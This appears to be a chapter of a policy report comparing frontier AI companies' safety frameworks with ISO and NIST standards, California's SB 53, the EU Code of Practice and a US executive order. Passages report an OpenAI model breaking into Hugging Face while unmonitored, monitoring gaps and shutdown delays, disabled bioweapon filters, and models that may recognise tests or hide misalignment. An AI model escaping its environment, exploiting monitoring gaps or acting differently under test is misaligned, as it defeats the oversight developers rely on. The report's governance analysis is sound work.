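Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate oversight body checks that it does so. Most company frameworks name someone responsible, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but they vary in how clearly they separate the two roles. According to a late-2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, Meta left release decisions to "a leadership team" without making clear who was on it, and xAI named no oversight body. The standards also call for enough staff and money to do the work, but most company frameworks were vague about this or did not mention it.

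Companies rarely explained their thresholds. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to account for several risks occurring together. The companies' frameworks usually stated a capability threshold and its safeguards without giving the reasoning that connected them.

ISO 14971 has a stricter rule than AI companies do for reusing earlier risk analyses. The maker of an infusion pump can rely on the analysis of an earlier pump only after systematically checking how the differences between the two could affect the hazards. AI companies also rely on earlier assessments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic decided that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model did not need a comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Anthropic did run automated tests and compare the model with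 its predecessors. But a new model can be about as capable overall as the old one and still differ in ways that matter for safety, such as being easier to persuade to drop its refusals. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether companies looked for such differences.

Guide 51 also calls for evaluating risk twice, once to choose safeguards and again after applying them to see whether they are enough. Company frameworks tend to merge these two decisions. Suppose a company will accept dangerous answers to at most 1 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. Without safeguards, its model gives dangerous answers to 1 in 50, so the company adds a filter that blocks 99% of them. The rate falls to 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the limit. A company that only looked up the safeguard required for the model's tier would have installed the filter and released the model. Microsoft was one of the few companies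 that compared the risk before and after applying safeguards.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the second evaluation. Meta assessed it before release, and Microsoft was willing to accept it if the model's benefits outweighed it. Most of the frameworks included much less detail on it and rarely described how the company would check that its safeguards were sufficient.

The last item, continual improvement, is more demanding than the updates that companies promise, because a company can update its framework without improving it. Under the standards, it should also assess whether its risk management is suitable, adequate and effective, and act on what it finds.

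### The frameworks in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic also publishes long risk reports and keeps a roadmap of dated safety goals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how it meets its legal obligations. The table covers these two companies, whose documents have changed most since the Oxford comparison.

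| Missing or weak in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for accepting a risk | Anthropic publishes a claim-by-claim argument. OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold | Largely |
| Continual improvement | OpenAI assesses its governance framework at least once a year. Anthropic reports progress on dated goals | Largely, on paper |
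| A link from test results to likelihood and severity | OpenAI estimates both for three of its four hazards, but its framework gives no probability that would be too high | Partly |
| Treatment of residual risk | OpenAI will not release a model above an "acceptable" level, which it does not define in numbers | Partly |
| Checks on safeguards | Both companies test their safeguards, but in 2026 both disclosed that one had not been running where it was needed | Partly |
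| Fixed triggers for consulting outsiders | OpenAI "may" consult them | No, though outsiders now have more access |
| A search for dangers not on the list | OpenAI still calls its process "holistic", a word whose meaning Ziosi and colleagues had found unclear | No |
| Resources | OpenAI's governance framework mentions allocating resources only for security | No |

OpenAI's fourth hazard is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. The company is still working out how to assess this hazard and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing before release. Its tiers for loss of control are also mostly exploratory. Progress on likelihood and severity is therefore greatest for weapons and cyberattacks, where company frameworks were already strongest.

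In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind commits to updating the framework at least once a year and to sharing information with governments when a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that the framework mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard and did not mention any channel for employees to report concerns. Anthropic had such a channel, and its current policy page links to a separate policy against retaliation. The institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

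### Safety cases and staged reviews

The safety case is the biggest change in how companies justify a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given context". A developer states a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a training run, the top claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim would be that the model cannot reach the internet, and the evidence would include the results of attempts to break out.

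A capability threshold concerns only the model, while a safety case also has to cover the network, the monitoring and the on-call staff, the areas where OpenAI's defences failed in 2026. The phrase "in a given context" suits training better than release, because only training has one definite setting.

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected properties at each new level of ability. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, it had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews between the research, internal use and release stages.

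OpenAI has also tightened its controls on research. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a separate mechanism can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, which may be long after the problem begins. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. Under those targets, a model that did something suspicious other than reach the internet could have kept running for an hour after detection.

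Anthropic makes a similar argument in its August 2026 risk report, using eight claims to argue that misaligned models will not cause a catastrophe. If the claims were independent, each was 95% likely and all had to be true, the argument would have only a 66% chance of holding. Anthropic's argument is stronger than that because some claims back up others. For example, it judges severe, hidden misalignment very unlikely, and separately considers what would happen if that judgement were wrong. But it thinks its safeguards would then be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument still depends heavily on the first judgement. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, an odd choice of reviewer because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

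### Safeguards that were not running

Companies now put real effort into testing their safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could defeat its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.) In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Ziosi and colleagues had wanted this kind of evidence, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

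A test of this kind shows how well a filter works when it is on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The danger may have been small, because contractors are easier to trace than the general public, but even a perfect score in red-teaming would not have revealed the problem.

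OpenAI had a similar failure with worse results. It was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That is a sensible way to save money, but one wrong estimate of a model's abilities can leave that model unmonitored.

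Both companies would have been helped by a rule in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which requires the manufacturer to verify that a safeguard is in place and, separately, that it works. A pump maker that tested its alarm thoroughly in the laboratory but shipped some pumps without one would fail the first check. An AI company could run that check by regularly sampling its traffic, including traffic from staff and contractors, and counting how much of it passed through each filter.

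OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is stronger evidence that the company devotes resources to managing risk than anything in its governance framework, but the company could cut that spending without breaking any published commitment on resources.

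### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside scrutiny has changed the most. Early company policies contained only "intentions to explore" oversight by third parties or boards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

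METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what outside reviewers can learn from a company's unpublished information. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI research. METR read a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. The second finding matters because a company that judges for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold has an obvious incentive to conclude that they have not.

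Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, so readers know when something important is missing.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. This overstates METR's independence, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. METR also proposed the type of policy that Anthropic and other companies adopted, so it may be better at checking whether a company follows such a policy than at questioning whether the policy is the right tool. Even so, an evaluator who can read internal data is much better placed than Ziosi and colleagues, who worked from published documents, and METR now has internal access at two competing companies.

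### Rules that companies can rewrite

The main objection to company frameworks is that the companies write them and can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 appear at first to fit this objection. On 7 August, the company determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, it announced that it needed an approach that went beyond that framework.

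But the changes the company made in those weeks were strict. It had already paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many other jobs paused until they met a higher security standard. Constantin reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023, and a company that followed an old document to the letter would have been less safe.

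A standards body could not have acted in 11 days. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC every three to 12. NIST's draft on misuse has been pending since January 2025. When new abilities and attacks appear every few months, it helps that companies can revise their frameworks quickly, and for tests and safeguards this advantage probably outweighs the objection.

It does much less to justify changes to how much risk the company will accept. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company publishes a marked-up copy of each revision so anyone can see what changed. That is good practice, but the people who would bear the risk still have no say. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a major update to publish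 the changes and its reasons, so it could release a model under a new rule that outsiders had not yet read. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions weakened companies' commitments.

A company could still revise its thresholds quickly, and avoid most of the temptation to loosen them, by applying different rules to stricter and looser thresholds. A stricter threshold would apply at once. A looser one would apply only to models that the company had not yet begun to train, and only after an outside evaluator had published an opinion on it. Companies do sometimes set a threshold too low in good faith, and these rules would then slow them down, but only by delaying one model.

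Such a rule would still be voluntary, and the company could repeal it. OpenAI itself is calling for mandatory national safety requirements and supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

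## How laws and governments use general and frontier-specific standards

The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are not binding on their own, and a company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. A law can change this by attaching legal consequences to an existing standard, without creating a new one.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The lightest method is a duty to consider, which requires a company to look at a standard and explain what it has done about it, but allows the company to do very little. California uses this method for frontier developers.

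A safe harbour protects a company that follows a standard. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

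Colorado's act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its safe harbour suited the retailer that used a tool to sift job applications. A similar safe harbour for catastrophic risk would work much less well, because a frontier developer could set a lenient risk tolerance, follow every subcategory of the AI RMF and still claim protection.

A presumption of compliance is stronger. In the European Union, standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows one that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker of an infusion pump can gain this presumption by following the European version of ISO 14971. An authority that thinks the pump is unsafe can still act, but it has to rebut the presumption.

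Courts can also treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care when no law mentions it. Following industry custom may not be enough, however. In the classic American case, *T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey because neither had a working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals also skipped a safeguard. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no developer could pay for a disaster that cost the public $20 trillion.

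### Who SB 53 binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that figure. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a retailer that retrains someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

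All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

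Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train the most capable model in the world without having to write a framework. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so the state could not impose them on the start-up even for failing to report an incident. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies, but a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations is not small in the ordinary sense.

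The law provides a way to correct this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider the thresholds in international standards and federal law, which gives those documents a second, indirect influence.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

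- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's numerical thresholds cover only the severity of harm. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched risks, but the law sets no probability above which a developer has to stop. A company could estimate a 1% chance that its model would cause 10,000 deaths, publish that figure accurately, and release the model without breaking SB 53, provided its own framework allowed the release.

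Some serious harms fall outside the definition. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so it does not fit the second category however many people it kills. Repeated smaller crimes may not count either. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, 128 successful attacks a year cause $102 million in damage. Ten times as many attacks would cause more than $1 billion, but that damage would be spread across 1,280 separate incidents.

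The law handles marginal risk better. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model already gives it, which removes one way for the baseline for marginal risk to rise with each release.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves out some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. An escape counts if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking test, and finding a gap in a network is not obviously deception. A cautious company would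 report such an event, but its lawyers could reasonably argue that it did not have to.

### What the duty to describe standards achieves

The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not name specific standards or practices, or require the company to adopt any.

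SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so how far a standard binds the developer depends on what the developer commits to in that framework. If a developer writes that its board will decide whether to proceed before every major training run, as the Berkeley profile recommends under Manage 1.1, the state can enforce that promise. Writing that the NIST AI RMF "informs" its approach also describes the approach, but commits the developer to almost nothing. Careful lawyers will therefore usually recommend the vaguer wording.

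The duty is still useful where general standards are strong. ISO 31000 separates the managers who own a risk from the body that oversees them, and ISO 14971 requires a check that each safeguard is actually in place. Both rules help frontier developers even without specific guidance on bioweapons, and most company frameworks score poorly on governance. The duty helps much less with deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the AI RMF leaves to each organisation.

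"Industry-consensus best practices" could fill some of the gap, but for frontier AI these come largely from the same few companies. If all of them leave out a safety margin, a developer without one still follows the consensus. The law's wording will matter more if an official frontier profile appears, because developers would then have to explain how they approach it, even if the legislature passes no new law.

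SB 53 contains a stronger link to outside standards, though only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply by following the federal document instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet that document's standards. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on any developer that opts in. The AI RMF would not qualify because it calls for organisations to communicate incidents but sets no deadlines, while California requires reports within 15 days in general and within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

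### What companies have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one of the documents companies have published under the law. It also covers European duties, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that a separate OpenAI company is responsible for each jurisdiction. The framework names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as influences, which is closer to the vaguer of the two sentences above. OpenAI lists its own research and signals first among its sources for judging whether a capability could cause severe harm, followed, where appropriate, by feedback from outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum and governments.

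The framework also shows how a company can change a legal definition by restating it. OpenAI includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An accident that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not as a threshold.

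Anthropic's proposed federal bill would apply at a similar threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

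The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. With so few companies covered, readers may learn little from totals vague enough to protect a company's identity.

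No one inspects the companies routinely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties. The law protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These protections are valuable because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a filter was off. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a developer whose model brings in that much in less than two and a half hours, as one earning $10 million a day would.

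### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it has no revenue test. The 100,000 chips in the example would reach the EU threshold in about three days.

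The Act sets out these duties in less than a page. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, expands them into ten commitments with detailed measures. The chapter is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

The Code combines the two methods of identifying risks that company frameworks and general standards tend to use separately. Signatories start with a structured search that covers the model's capabilities and other possible sources of risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out. Regardless of the results, they must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

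For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, normally based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must make it acceptable before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

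The Code does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the developer decides how much risk to accept, as in California. Before placing a model on the market, the developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons for accepting the risk. The Commission can find those reasons inadequate, whereas California's attorney general can act only if the company breaks its own framework or another duty in the law.

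The Code also sets stricter rules for reporting incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must then send further reports until it has resolved the incident.

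The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can't rely on the Code as a ready-made way to do so.

### Why standards for high-risk systems do not fill the gap

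European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, including one on risk management. Frontier developers cannot simply use these standards, because they belong to the part of the Act that covers "high-risk" AI systems, which is separate from the part that covers frontier models.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Recruitment is a listed use, so the retailer's sifting tool is high-risk even if it runs on a very simple model. The tool's supplier has to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A harmonised standard can set out how to do this, for instance by testing pass rates for men and women, and a supplier that follows the standard can then be presumed to comply.

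A frontier model falls under the other part of the Act because of its general capabilities, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Suppose the model's developer followed the high-risk standard perfectly for one recruitment product. It would have good evidence that the product treated applicants fairly, but none about bioweapons, the security of the weights or the model's behaviour during training. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, so it would not extend to the developer's duties on systemic risk.

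The AI Act also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Until one exists, developers can rely on the Code to help demonstrate compliance. The Code has a weaker legal status because, unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The meaning of "state of the art"

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and signatories of the Code commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework. How strict the Code is depends heavily on what "state of the art" means.

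The legal standard could mean the best that leading companies do now. This reading is practical because a company can see what it has to match by looking at its rivals. But Stelling and colleagues found that a developer copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still get only a little over half of the maximum score. The legal standard would also stop rising if every company stopped improving.

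"State of the art" could also mean the best that research has shown to be possible, whether or not any company does it. The Code is closer to this meaning, since its glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This is better for safety, but a developer may struggle to know which recent papers it has to follow, and some promising methods will turn out not to work.

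German law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished between generally accepted technical rules, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. Generally accepted rules are what most practitioners already follow. The state of the art covers more advanced methods that have proved workable, even if most firms have not adopted them. The state of science and technology is the strictest standard and applies to nuclear plants. It requires every precaution considered necessary under the latest scientific knowledge, and a plant cannot be licensed if nobody can yet build those precautions.

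The choice of level matters for models that can recognise tests. Under the middle German level, a developer could use the best available behaviour test and disclose its weakness. Under the strictest level, it might have to wait until researchers could tell whether the model was behaving well only because it suspected a test. The Code's wording falls between the two. The strictest reading would probably halt some frontier development, and one would expect European lawmakers to have said so explicitly if they had meant that.

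METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and secondarily on SB 53 and common elements of company policies. METR warns that it does not believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it may not fully comply with the rules. A company could therefore have a section under every heading in the Code and still fail its central requirement. Under the AI Act, the Commission judges whether the content meets that requirement.

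The Commission has had little time to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. They began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards or a withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the Code. For a developer with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian penalty for one violation.

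### A classified threshold in Washington

The US federal government has taken a narrower approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, mainly concerns cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attacks.

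Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score, amount of computing power or description of such a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which are organisations that get early access so that they can, for example, fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

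All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and a developer that refuses access faces no penalty. The order also makes no use of the AI RMF, the government's own general framework, and instead begins a new test for the catastrophic risk that worried the government most. The director of NIST is consulted, but the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge.

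A benchmark is more specific than anything in SB 53 or the Code, because a model either reaches the score or does not, but it is also harder to scrutinise. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party is equipped to catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, which already work with the same agencies and do not depend on developers' money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital or bank currently cannot find out how to qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that AI companies help design the voluntary framework, while the benchmark is closed to the public.

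*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in July that officials were negotiating release standards covering benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets access at home and abroad. CBS News reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it.

### A proposal for common hazard levels

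*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short proposal from November 2026, would have the government itself define hazard levels. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set the levels, specify the safeguards required at each, and test the levels against real incidents. The proposal names no author or sponsor, so its prospects are hard to judge.

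This would address two weaknesses of company frameworks. A "high" rating would mean the same thing for every developer, and companies would no longer decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. It would also give NIST a much more prescriptive role than it has under the AI RMF.

The comparison with nuclear facilities offers limited reassurance because a model's risk level is harder to measure. The Department of Energy can assign a facility to a hazard category largely by how much radioactive material it holds. An inspector can weigh this material, and its weight stays the same whatever the operator does. A model's level would depend on tests that the model may recognise, and its abilities can grow when a user connects a new tool. The agencies would have to decide how powerful the tools used in testing should be and how often to repeat the tests.

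The proposal would also place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the examiners would not need the company's permission. But the proposal does not give them an explicit power to stop a training run or a release, and it does not yet specify the consequences for a civilian chatbot developer that ignores them. It details penalties only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, where a company that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly disregarded warning signs could be liable for the resulting harm.

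### One theft under four sets of rules

Suppose a foreign spy copies the weights of a frontier model, and the developer finds out a week later. Nobody has been hurt.

SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident, because unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The EU Code gives the developer five days to report it. Executive Order 14409 does not require a report. Under the November proposal, an on-site examiner would probably hear of the theft, and a defence contractor would have to tell the government about a significant security incident.

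| Instrument | How specific it is | Who can scrutinise a developer | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ten topics for a framework and a definition of catastrophe, but no limit on risk | The public reads frameworks and model reports; the state receives confidential reports | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| EU Code | Four specified risks, required tiers and reporting deadlines, but no figure for acceptable risk | The Commission receives detailed reports; the public may see summaries | None for leaving the Code, but a breach of the AI Act can cost 3% of turnover |
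| Executive Order 14409 | A precise but classified threshold for hacking | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |
| Hazard-level proposal | Common levels and safeguards, not yet written | Federal examiners inside companies | Described in detail only for defence AI |

The EU Code is the strongest of the four for now, mainly because a regulator can reject a developer's reasoning and impose large fines. California's law makes more information public. A journalist can read a company's framework and the summary of its tests, and an employee who notices a broken promise has legal protection for reporting it. The executive order could still catch a dangerous hacking model before release, but only if the developer cooperates and the secret threshold is set at the right level.

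SB 53 may not last in its present form, because a federal law could override it. In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that week to ask for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell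 Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

A duty of care would need some measure of "reasonable steps". NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary might well start with the AI RMF. If the AI RMF were the only measure, a developer could answer the request by showing that it had set its own risk tolerance and stayed within it.

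## Adapting a general framework or writing a new one

A regulator who wanted a stricter test of reasonable steps than the AI RMF provides could get one in four ways. NIST could revise the AI RMF. NIST or an outside group could add a profile, as Barrett and colleagues did at Berkeley. A standards body could write a new standard for frontier AI, with its own structure and terms. Or the regulator could adapt rules from nuclear power, aviation, medical devices or another industry that already manages rare disasters.

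The table compares the four options on speed, shared vocabulary (whether people in different companies and countries use terms the same way), depth, auditability and legitimacy (whether the public has good reason to accept the authors' authority).

| Option | Speed | Shared vocabulary | Depth | Auditability | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the general framework | Slow | Strong | Low, because retailers have to use it too | Low | High, but exposed to politics |
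| Add a profile | Fast if someone pays for updates | Strong | Medium to high | Medium | Depends on the author |
| Write a frontier standard | Slow in formal bodies, fast for independent groups | Weak at first | High | High if it contains definite requirements | High in formal bodies, lower elsewhere |
| Adapt another industry's rules | Slow where it needs a new law | Mixed | High for governance, low for testing models | High | High if a regulator enforces them |

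For the next few years, a profile looks like the best place for guidance that changes slowly, such as who can stop a training run. Test methods belong in a shorter document that its authors can replace every few months. Under any of the four options, a legislature or regulator still has to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

### Catastrophes and present harms

Specialised guidance on catastrophic risk could draw money and staff away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. If a developer has 20 people working on risk, and a new standard requires enough red-teaming and containment testing to occupy 18 of them, two are left for everything else. If nobody then had time to check the model for bias, applicants to the retailer could suffer. Company frameworks already give priority to catastrophic risk, because their thresholds seldom cover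 discrimination.

Discrimination and privacy laws fill part of the gap, because they still apply when a frontier standard leaves those harms out. A single profile can also cover both kinds of harm. The Berkeley profile lists correlated bias as well as loss of control, and much of the work it recommends, such as keeping a risk register and reporting faults to customers, helps with both. For example, a developer could use the same channel to report a leaked medical record and an escaped AI agent.

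But listing both kinds of harm does not ensure that both get attention. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers twelve risks without ranking them, so a hurried team can work on whichever it finds easiest. A profile that set a minimum amount of work for each group of harms would protect the two people in the example better than one long list.

### What a profile inherits

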